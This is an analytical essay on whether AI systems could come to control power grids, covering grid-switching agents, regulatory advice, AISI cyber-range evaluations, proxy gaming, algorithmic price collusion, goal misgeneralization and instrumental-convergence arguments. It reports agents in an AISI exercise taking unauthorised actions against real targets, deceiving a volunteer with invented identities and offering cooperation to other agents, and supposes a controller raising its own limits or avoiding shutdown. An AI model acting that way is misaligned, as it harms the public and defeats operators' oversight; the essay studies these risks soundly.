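Two power plants, producing 60 and 40 MW, feed the same substation. Two lines lead from it to a city that needs 100 MW. Line A carries current three times as easily as line B, so it takes 75 MW and line B takes 25 MW. Line A's limit is 70 MW, so it is overloaded. The agent now puts the 60-MW plant and line A on one busbar, puts the 40-MW plant and line B on the other, and opens the switch between them. Each line then carries only its own plant's output, which is 60 MW on line A and 40 MW on line B. This removes the overload without changing either plant's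 output or the city's supply.

A person can work that out for one substation, but the number of choices grows quickly. A substation with n connections and two busbars has 2^(n−1) different arrangements, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Ten connections give 512 arrangements, and two such substations give 512 × 512, or 262,144. Many of them would be useless or dangerous, but an operator with five minutes cannot test them all, and neither can an ordinary program that runs a full calculation for each.

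The learning agent gets around this by practising beforehand. It receives a reward r at each step, perhaps for low losses and lines within their limits, and it learns to choose actions that make the following total as large as possible:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future points. Suppose an action gains 5 points now but leads to an overload that loses 100 points six steps later, or half an hour in simulated time. If γ is 0.99, the agent counts the future loss as 100 × 0.99⁶, or about 94 points, and learns to avoid the action. If γ is 0.5, it counts the same loss as about 1.6 points and learns to take the action. The developers therefore determine how far ahead the controller plans when they choose γ.

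Strong entries often added conventional safeguards. They shortlisted possible actions, stayed inactive until a line approached its limit, and simulated the best few actions before choosing one. In 2021 the organisers also asked for agents that would warn a human operator when they predicted they would fail, which was a step away from full automation. Researchers have since tried language models on the same test networks, and Mylonas and colleagues say the results show both promise and limits.

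None of this put a learning agent in charge of a national grid. A simulated network contains only the failures its designers thought of, and a mistake there only lowers the agent's score. But the competitions showed that software can find useful switching actions among more options than people could search, and operators under pressure might value that.

### What pushes operators to delegate

Speed is the strongest reason to give AI systems control of grids. As grids lose the inertia of spinning generators, frequency changes faster and staff have less time to respond. AI programs already find and isolate some faults on transmission lines. RAND describes a grid that increasingly works second by second, faster than people can follow.

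The networks are also becoming more complicated. A control room that used to deal with a few hundred power stations may soon have to account for millions of electric cars and batteries. Mylonas and colleagues point out that operators already have to move between several screens and run simulations under time pressure. A company that cannot hire enough experienced staff has one more reason to automate, although automation may leave new staff with fewer chances to gain experience.

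Cost is another reason to use AI on grids. US electricity prices were on course to rise 13 percent between 2022 and 2025, and CSIS considers it reasonable to expect data centres to use close to 10 percent of the country's electricity within the decade. Getting more out of existing lines is cheaper and quicker than building new ones. In its AI Action Plan, the US government also treats slow adoption of AI as a problem to solve.

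Adoption by some operators may also put pressure on the rest to adopt AI. RAND ran thousands of simulations of a working grid while increasing the number of operators who had AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to decline once enough operators had it. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it could not interpret their neighbours' actions or respond in time. A real operator in that position would have good reason to buy AI too, even if everyone had been better off before. The simulations do not show whether performance would recover once all the operators had AI.

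### What holds them back

Electricity companies are cautious by habit and by law. In North America, grid operators can be fined for breaking mandatory reliability standards. Certified staff decide when to switch lines or otherwise change the state of the network. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI used as a safety component in electricity supply. A grid operator that wanted to replace its certified staff with a language model would first have to persuade a regulator.

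Nobody has fully settled who would be responsible if an AI controller failed. The software's maker could blame the utility's data, and the utility could blame the software. Auditors may be unable to trace why a learned controller acted as it did, which leaves the utility with little evidence to give an inquiry after a blackout. A control-room manager who is blamed for outages but gets little credit for a slightly lower bill has good reason to wait before adopting such a system.

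Divided ownership also slows the spread of AI control over grids. AI could run a continental network only if dozens of companies agreed to connect a single system, or separately bought systems that worked together. The second is easier to imagine. If many utilities bought assistants built on the same underlying model, they could all share its faults without having agreed to share control. Thapa and colleagues warn about this kind of common exposure through shared models and suppliers.

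So far, these barriers have mostly kept utilities from using AI widely on the grid. The Federation of American Scientists identified 12 valuable uses of AI on the grid, and CSIS reports that US utilities do not apply even the most mature of them at scale. But most of the barriers depend on habits and rules, which people can change. A few years of good results from cautious trials would weaken the case for keeping them.

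### What governments advise

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, published joint advice on using AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that act on physical equipment. The advice is titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), and the agencies behind it include CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

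The agencies classify AI uses on a standard scale from Level 0 (sensors and switches) to Levels 4 and 5 (a company's business networks). They place most prediction programs at Levels 0 to 3, where local controllers might use them to spot faults or keep a process in a safe state. Language models typically run at Levels 4 and 5, using data copied out of the control network. Some manufacturers now build AI into equipment, including models that predict how grid frequency will change, and a few of these products need an internet connection. A utility could therefore acquire AI in its control systems through an ordinary equipment purchase. The agencies advise buyers to ask suppliers what AI a product contains and to insist on being able to turn it off.

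CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and make up plausible information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to ensure that any process that uses AI can fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and that problems with a system in active control can escalate before operators notice them.

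The agencies' advice can achieve only so much, because nobody can approve each move of a controller that has to act within a second. Engineers instead have to decide in advance what the controller may do and at what reading it must hand over to ordinary automation. The agencies recommend setting such thresholds. Their advice is voluntary, however, and they admit that existing technical standards for AI mainly suit office systems.

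By spring 2026 the agencies had turned their attention to AI agents. The US signals-intelligence agency described new joint guidance on the risks of agents in critical infrastructure (NSA 2026). CISA (2026) said organisations were increasingly integrating such agents into "mission-critical environments" and named three dangers: agents gaining permissions they should not have, behaviour that nobody designed, and unclear accountability. The quoted phrase covers much more than power grids, so it is weak evidence that agents are running any, but the guidance does show that the governments concerned no longer treat the possibility as remote.

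Informal use of AI may spread faster than official projects. Thapa and colleagues find that infrastructure organisations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it. They also describe staff who use unapproved tools to troubleshoot or write code. A utility might ban AI from its control room and still install relay settings that an engineer drafted with a chatbot.

AI systems already control parts of power grids in a narrow sense, since software trades for large batteries and coordinates household devices without human approval. Operators have not given AI general command of a high-voltage network, and doing so would take many separate decisions over years. Most plausibly, they will extend its authority one task at a time, and each step will seem small compared with the one before.

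### What AI agents can break into

An AI system could also take control that nobody gave it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well agents attack computer networks by running them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range imitates a company's office network. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

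Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete the office attack in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

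AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model has since completed the office attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the office attack in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model's true success rate were the same on every attempt, a result of 3 in 10 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who can easily try again does not need a high rate, and a single success is enough to show that the model can complete the attack.

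The trend matters at least as much as the result. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and it tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost a threefold increase per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either rate predicted. Their exact scores are uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the new models nearly always solve them.

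AISI's ranges are easier than real networks in several ways. They are small, nobody is defending them, and the agent starts with access to the network. The agent is also not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says its results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world.

By September 2026 that limitation was less reassuring than it had been in spring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This assessment conflicts with the argument that AI agents can attack only undefended networks. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and it strengthened its protections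 before release. It did not say that the model could take over a power grid.

Companies can restrict who uses their most capable models, but only for a time. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI adds that these figures can't be used to predict whether open models will also match the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

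### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An AI system takes control of a grid only if it does something nobody asked for. If a person tells it to attack a utility, that person is committing an ordinary crime with a new tool. In July 2026, AISI saw agents do things nobody had asked for, in the incident that ended with its staff isolating the machines within an hour.

The agents were solving a cybersecurity exercise, which AISI ran 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it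 noted that in several cases only a person's alertness stopped the agent from succeeding.

The test setup explains some of the agents' misbehavior. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they had not escaped from a sealed test. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the public cannot buy the models without those filters. In some runs, an error led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going outside its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, though OpenAI says the instructions did identify which networks were part of the exercise.

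AISI does not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. If they thought everything was a game, their behaviour is weaker evidence of malice, but a control room still could not rely on an agent that mistakes a working substation for an exercise. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

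The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the finding is evidence against the idea that the problem will disappear on its own in newer models. These cases also suggest that AI agents sometimes attack outside systems without being told to.

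### From a breach to control of a grid

All of these agents were far from controlling a power grid. They attacked computers and software projects, and nothing in the results shows that they could have operated real high-voltage equipment. An intruder at a utility would have to get from the office network to the control network, which careful companies keep separate. The intruder would then face old and unusual equipment that differs from one site to the next, so success at one company would not give access to another company's substations.

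Cutting off power is also far easier than running a grid. In December 2015, human attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. They did not have to match supply to demand continuously, as an AI system directing a grid would. The system would also have to cope with equipment failures, contend with relays and governors that act automatically, and either hide its orders from the staff or stop the staff from intervening. Cyberattacks by AI could therefore cause a sudden blackout much sooner than they could achieve the long diversion of electricity that the full scenario describes.

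One of these obstacles, getting into the network, shrinks when operators adopt AI themselves. AISI's ranges start the agent inside the network, and a control-room assistant would also start there because its owner installed it. It may already have a map of the network, passwords and a connection to the dispatch software. CISA and its partners advise utilities to send data out of the control network to the AI instead of letting the AI connect inward. If a utility follows that advice, an assistant that goes beyond its instructions still has to break in; otherwise, it may need only to use a permission that somebody forgot to remove.

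## How a system that runs a grid could pursue the wrong ends

The Ends premise requires a system that steers a grid effectively toward a result its operators did not intend. The system need not be conscious or malicious, just as a thermostat with crossed wires keeps heating a hot room without wanting to. The operators may have written down the wrong objective, chosen a measurement that becomes unreliable once a program optimises it, or trained a controller that learned something other than what they meant to teach.

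### An objective that leaves something out

RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that maximised the grid's performance. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. On a freezing evening, District A has 50,000 modern homes that need 2 kW each, and District B has 25,000 older homes that need 4 kW each because they leak heat. Each district needs 100 MW, but the grid has only 160 MW for the two of them. The operator tells a program to keep as many homes heated as possible:

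maximise a + b, subject to 2a + 4b ≤ 160,000, a ≤ 50,000 and b ≤ 25,000

Here a and b are the numbers of homes served in each district, and 160,000 is the supply in kilowatts. One megawatt heats 500 homes in A but only 250 in B, so the program serves all of A first, which takes 100 MW. The other 60 MW heats 15,000 homes in B. In total, 65,000 homes have heat, and the 10,000 without it are all in B.

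Cutting both districts by 20 percent would heat only 60,000 homes, so that plan scores worse on the program's objective. The program fully meets its objective by putting every cut on the district whose homes lose heat fastest. If it recalculates every five minutes and keeps no record of which homes have already gone without heat, it will choose the same plan each time, and the same 10,000 homes could stay cold all night.

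Giving the homes in B more weight does not solve this. If each of them counts as w homes, a megawatt is worth 250w points in B and 500 in A. The cuts stay the same while w is below 2, but once w exceeds 2, the program serves all of B and puts every cut on A. At exactly 2, every way of dividing the cuts scores the same, so no weight ensures that the cuts are shared. A limit works better, such as a rule that no more than 25 percent of the homes in any district may lose power.

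| Instruction | Homes heated in A | Homes heated in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat as many homes as possible | 50,000 | 15,000 | 65,000 |
| Same, but a home in B counts as 2.5 homes | 30,000 | 25,000 | 55,000 |
| Same as the first, but no district loses over 25 percent | 42,500 | 18,750 | 61,250 |
| Cut both districts equally | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The limit leaves 3,750 more homes cold than the original instruction does, and somebody has to decide that the fairer result is worth it.

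An ordinary solver with no AI would make the same choice, but an engineer can find the omission by reading one line of the formula. A reinforcement-learning controller rewarded for the same total could arrive at the same plan, but the rule it learned would be harder to inspect.

### A measure that stops measuring

Operators often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, which is easier to measure and usually rises and falls with it. Suppose a utility wants few homes to lose power and counts the outages that its smart meters report. Newer meters send a last message when the power fails, but older ones do not. As long as outages occur at random, the reports might capture a steady 80 percent of them, which is good enough for planning.

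The utility then has a program choose which streets to disconnect during a shortage, and gives it the goal of keeping reported outages low. Disconnecting streets with old meters adds nothing to the count, so the program disconnects those. Reported outages fall to zero while thousands of homes have no power. The count was a fair measure until a program started to optimise it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

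Profit is the most important proxy on real grids. In many wholesale electricity markets, sellers offer power at prices they choose, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. A battery earns money by charging when power is plentiful and selling when it is scarce, which is also what the grid needs. But a large battery can raise the price by holding power back. If it sells 100 MW at $100 per megawatt-hour, it earns $10,000 in an hour. If it holds back 40 MW, and a costlier gas plant then sets the price at $200, the remaining 60 MW earns $12,000, and the battery still has the unsold energy to sell later.

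### Bidding programs that keep prices high

Learning programs can raise electricity prices above the competitive level, which is the price if every company bid its true cost, without anyone suggesting it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generating companies on a small network, each with its own reinforcement-learning agent that sought only its own profit. The agents did not communicate when they bid. The paper's 18 versions of the simulation had different demand, costs and line limits, and each ran for 100,000 market rounds. Prices were generally a little above the competitive level, but far above it when lines could fill up.

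High prices alone do not prove that the agents coordinated, because a plant behind a congested transmission line can charge more on its own. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore took three suspicious cases and forced one agent to maximize its short-term profit. In two of them, other agents lowered their bids, which cut the deviating agent's profit, and then went back to bidding high. Cartels punish cheats in much the same way. When the researchers removed the agents' memory and nearly all the weight they gave to future profit, the punishment stopped, but bids did not consistently fall. Ordinary market power therefore explains part of the high price even in these two cases, and it seems to explain all of it in the third.

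The researchers had picked the cases most likely to show collusion, so two cases out of three is not an estimate of how often it happens. During training, part of the agents' learning software also had access to information about the whole market that real competitors would not normally share.

Prices can rise without coordination. In *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated power markets for testing learning agents, 66 generators on a model of the British system learned to bid about 1.5 times their costs. Depending on the learning method, this raised their combined profits by £643 million or £917 million over 36 test days. Their bids stopped near the point where no generator could gain by raising its bid alone, although all of them could have gained a lot by raising their bids together. On two other networks, bids were only 1.07 to 1.29 times cost.

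Language models can produce a similar result with no training in the market. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), a small OpenAI model bid for 10 households with spare solar power and 10 that wanted to buy it. Buyers could always get power from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents. In theory, the price should be 15 cents, where nobody gains by changing only their own bid. Over 100 rounds, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Each agent was instructed only to maximise its own gain over future rounds. Sellers' agents inferred from past prices that buyers would accept a little more, and buyers' agents kept accepting because 18 cents was still less than the utility's 20. With a simple trial-and-error program in place of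 the language model, the price levelled off at about 16.5 cents.

Other results give reason to doubt that such programs will collude in practice. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a simulation of a 39-node network in which learning generators began with high prices and moved to more competitive ones within about 200 training episodes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the wider field, cites work in which learned collusion broke down once the programs left their training environment, and notes that most experiments use one simple learning method that companies may hardly use. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that programs running batteries quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions, but argued that the cause could be a poor search for alternatives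 rather than sophistication, in which case better programs might compete harder.

These simulations fit the Ends premise only loosely, because an agent that raises its owner's profit is doing what the owner asked, even though the regulator who designed the market wanted something else. The simulations do show that programs can produce a bad result for a grid even when each one meets its own objective.

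### Evidence from Australian batteries

Real bids give stronger evidence than simulations. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examined batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026. Two programs, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, placed the bids for two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify. Many of the programs' customers compete with one another.

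For individual batteries, Eschenbaum recalculated the market as if the battery had offered more of its power at the going price. If the owner would have gained, the battery's restraint needs an explanation. One possibility is that the software also takes account of the losses that a lower price would cause to other firms' batteries that use the same program. In that case, the bids should satisfy

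owner's gain + λ × change in the other firms' profit ≤ 0

λ is the weight the software gives to the other firms' profit. It is 0 if the software counts only the owner's profit and 1 if it counts both equally. Suppose offering 10 MW more would earn the owner $100 and cost the other firms $150. Software with λ at 0 would make the offer. If the owner's software does not make it, its λ must be at least 100/150, or about 0.67.

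When one program controlled roughly 30 to 70 percent of the battery capacity close to setting the price, Eschenbaum's estimates of λ were 0.75 or higher, and mostly 1. The effect did not appear below 30 percent. To check whether the batteries were only responding to the price, Eschenbaum repeated the test with 500 comparison groups of batteries that used different software but were equally exposed to price changes. None of these groups explained the restraint as well as shared software did. The effect was strongest in bids that the software changed within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are accurate, so hindsight probably does not explain it.

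Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market but could grow as companies build more batteries. The software seems to have passed up profit that its own customer could have made, so this case fits the Ends premise better than the simulations do. An owner may still gain over a year, because competitors' batteries hold back too. Observers cannot tell from the bids whether anyone designed the software to behave this way.

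### A goal learned in training

Operators can choose the right objective, measure it properly and still get a controller that pursues something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from a badly specified objective. The controller learns a goal that earns high scores in training but leads to bad results in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent trained in a game where keys opened boxes. In a new version of the game, it kept skilfully collecting keys even though most were no longer useful.

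Something similar could happen to an emergency controller on a grid. Suppose its developers train it on thousands of simulated emergencies and correctly reward it for keeping frequency and voltage within limits. Every simulated emergency is a shortage of power, so disconnecting customers quickly always helps. The controller could learn to keep the network within limits or to reduce demand. Both would earn the same score in training, so the developers could not tell which it had learned.

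On a day like 28 April 2025 in Spain, when the voltage is too high, disconnecting customers can raise it further. A controller that had learned to reduce demand would disconnect them quickly and accurately, and when the network didn't recover, it would disconnect more.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the danger arises when the training situations are too similar, or when a proxy matches the intended goal in training but later stops matching it. Both conditions apply to the hypothetical controller. Its "goal" here only describes its behaviour, so the argument does not depend on what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

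RAND also warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data hardly covered. That is a failure of competence, and better predictions of what the system's actions will do would help. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that better predictions can make matters worse if the goal itself is wrong, because the system then plans more competently toward the wrong result.

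The evidence for this failure comes from outside the power industry. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the first experimental demonstrations, in which agents could, for example, still avoid obstacles but went to the wrong place. Nobody has shown the same failure in a controller on a working grid. Engineers who had read the reports on the Spanish blackout would also add high-voltage emergencies to the training, which would fix this example but wouldn't cover an emergency nobody had thought of.

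### A bad result with no bad goal

RAND simulations show that a grid can go wrong even when every operator has a sensible objective. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) modelled operators that generate power and operators that take it on behalf of groups of customers. A heavy penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand tied each operator's payoff to the welfare of the whole system. The grid's performance still fell as more operators used AI.

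At each step, the model picks one operator to change its output or consumption. The operator usually takes the option with the highest payoff but occasionally takes a worse one, with a probability proportional to

e^(T × payoff)

where a higher T means fewer bad choices. If T is 1 and an option pays 6 units less than the best one, the operator chooses it about 400 times less often. That sounds safe, but over 1,000 steps it would still happen two or three times.

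In the model that produced the decline, "AI" means only that an operator can choose any possible level of output or consumption, while operators without it can move only a little from their current level. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each kind and ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. The system approached the best result faster with many AI operators than with few, but more runs then fell into a much worse state.

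The longer list of options caused the decline. A bad choice from the full list could change output so much that the next operator often could not compensate. Operators without AI steadied the system because their mistakes were small. The working paper attributes the decline more to the size of the mistakes than to any difficulty in interpreting AI operators' moves. In a baseline version where every operator had the full list, runs that settled in the bad state never recovered, which suggests that giving everyone AI would not solve the problem.

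Faster decisions, more reliable communications and a better chance of picking the best option did not cause the slide. The slide disappeared when Tapia and colleagues limited AI operators to small moves. The results were then somewhat worse than in the best runs, but still far better than the bad state.

The working paper is exploratory, and its model contains no overloaded lines or cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the earlier results they built on. Their AI operator is a rule that chooses at random from a longer list, and a real system might make fewer mistakes. The simulation is therefore a poor forecast of how a real grid would behave, but it shows that testing each operator's system separately could miss the danger.

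### What constraints, testing and monitoring catch

A power engineer could fairly object that no sensible company would connect such programs to a network without safeguards. Hard constraints rule out dangerous actions, tests find mistakes before they affect customers, and market monitors look for suspicious bids. A narrow optimiser also has no ends of its own. If it assigns every power cut to District B, an engineer can add a line to the formula without the program resisting.

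This reply is largely convincing for forecasting programs and dispatch solvers. Their objectives are written down, and testers can run them on data from thousands of cold evenings to look for districts that always fare worst. The operator may still miss something, and people may suffer before anyone notices, but the Recovery premise is unlikely to hold for a program that engineers can correct in an afternoon.

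The reply is weaker for controllers that learn. Constraints help when the developers can list the safe actions, as the limit on large moves did in Tapia and colleagues' model, but they exclude only what somebody thought to exclude. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulation, prices rose far above the competitive level even though the market had line limits and a price cap of €4,000 per megawatt-hour. Testing has a similar gap, because a controller that has learned the wrong goal behaves well in every situation that resembles its training. Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, advise regulators to set up sandboxes, protected environments where companies can try out AI before they connect it to the grid. A sandbox would catch many errors if it included unusual emergencies and several companies' systems running together.

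Market monitoring works best on conventional plants. A monitor can compare a gas plant's bid with the price of gas, but a battery has no fuel bill. Its cost of selling now is the money it could make by selling later, which depends on a forecast. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that grid operators therefore lack a clear test for withholding by batteries. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) shows that a battery too small to affect prices may also hold energy back because it has little stored and the price might rise. In California, according to *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (2025), the rules allow batteries to withhold, and it is hard to tell caution from an attempt to raise prices. A monitor who checks which company owns each battery would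 also miss the Australian effect, which arose between different owners using the same software.

Supervision can still change how bidding programs behave. Abada and Lambin found that a regulator could steer battery programs toward better results by intervening while the programs were learning. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Oversight made the language-model sellers less likely to collude, but pressure to make more profit, which a real trading company would probably apply, made collusion more likely.

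The engineers' reply is weakest for AI agents. An agent told to reduce the number of limit violations on a network could change the output of some power plants. If it also had permission to edit settings, it could raise the limits, and the violations would disappear from the screen while the lines overheated. A hard constraint protects the grid only if the agent cannot change it. Engineers can forbid changes to the limits, but an agent that writes its own code and uses general-purpose tools has far more possible actions than anyone can list. AISI's agents took several actions that nobody had asked for.

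## Whether such a system would gather resources for itself

The Resources premise concerns systems that would try to get more power plants or faster computers for themselves because these help them reach some other goal. Researchers call anything a system pursues for this reason an instrumental goal. The program that left 10,000 homes in District B without heat never tried to get such resources.

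### Why so many goals call for more resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will appear unless someone specifically counteracts them. Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose job is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch anything once it is off.

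The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more generally in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described how this could end badly through what he called infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the world into equipment for achieving its goal and people suffer as a side effect. The goal can be harmless. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested that a program trying to prove a mathematical conjecture might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

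Whether a system gathers resources for itself depends heavily on how its objective is phrased. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grid controller has a 10 percent chance of failing to get the network through the next storm, and each extra block of computers halves that chance by letting it plan better.

| Instruction | When the controller stops adding computers |
|---|---|
| Make the chance of failure as small as possible | Never, because each block halves whatever chance is left |
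| Get the chance of failure below 1 percent | After four blocks, at about 0.6 percent |
| Make the chance small, but count each block as costing 1 percentage point | After three blocks, because a fourth would remove only about 0.6 of a point |

Only the first instruction leads to infrastructure profusion, and engineers normally write something closer to the other two. Bostrom answers that a target may not prevent the problem, because a system can never be completely sure that it has met the target and so may keep gathering resources to check. But that follows only if the system treats a little more certainty as worth any amount of resources, which is another form of the first instruction.

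In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) includes instrumental goals in a six-premise argument about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. He holds that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. The grid scenario requires less than that, since a system could divert electricity for months with no prospect of ruling the world.

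### A theorem about keeping options open

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give part of the argument a mathematical basis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their theorem in detail, then criticises the conclusions people draw from it.

The theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. Later rewards count for less according to γ, the number that also sets how far ahead a learning grid controller plans. A state's power is how well an agent could do from there on average, given uncertainty about which rewards it has:

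power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state − reward of the state itself)

Subtracting the state's own reward leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a simple example, an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently into one of three outcomes, such as running a battery fleet, a wind farm or a data centre. The four outcomes earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step, but nobody knows which earns which. Shutdown earns 4 points in six of the 24 possible assignments, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three-quarters.

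The power figures follow from the same count. Being shut down is worth 2.5 on average. An agent that can still reach the other three outcomes can pick the best of them, which is worth 4 in three-quarters of the cases and 3 in the rest, for an average of 3.75.

Turner and colleagues proved in general that if the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards. Here "most" means that the first state has more power under at least as many assignments as the second does. They also showed that moving toward the larger set of futures tends to be the best action. Shutdown leads only to itself, so avoiding it is best under most assignments.

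Neither result is about electricity, money or computers. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the best strategies for a far-sighted agent would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The Resources premise depends on this conjecture, because the theorem alone supports only a preference for keeping options open.

The three-quarters figure also depends on drawing goals at random. Suppose training makes 60 percent of systems prefer shutdown when someone tells them to shut down, while the other 40 percent still have random goals. Three-quarters of that 40 percent, or 30 percent of all systems, would avoid shutdown. Most systems would now switch off, though a grid operator would still find 30 percent alarming. The mathematics is the same, but the result now depends mainly on how well the training works.

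### What the critics dispute

Thorstad objects that counting the goals an agent might have had gives little evidence about the goal it does have. In the small case, an agent that gives shutdown 4 points will shut down. The 18 other assignments describe different agents, and developers are trying to build the kind that shuts down.

His second example uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can move about and count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland offered nine outcomes and there were three elsewhere, random goals would favour Dreamland in 9 cases out of 12. By the original reasoning, engineers could then make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see all nine outcomes as much the same, then the number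 of outcomes is not a good guide to what an agent would do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

The reply is that real goals could be worse than random ones. Developers train agents to succeed at tasks, and this training reinforces habits that help with many tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that such training gives an AI goals at several levels, including gaining capabilities that make it more successful in general. If so, the case for resource-seeking no longer depends on the theorem but on a claim about training, which researchers can test.

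Another objection is that resources can be useful to an AI system without the system taking control from humanity to get them. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together: that some things would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many agents will pursue them so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system that valued electricity might likewise value the customers who need it.

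For a grid, the second claim matters most. A dispatch system could keep a data centre at full power during a shortage without any plan to disempower anyone, so refuting the third claim leaves the grid scenario largely intact. Thorstad's bank robber example still applies on a smaller scale, because somebody has to show that the system would value the extra computing power more than the homes it cuts off.

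Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A system running a power grid has an even plainer reason not to attack people, but only while it still depends on them to repair lines, deliver fuel and replace worn-out chips.

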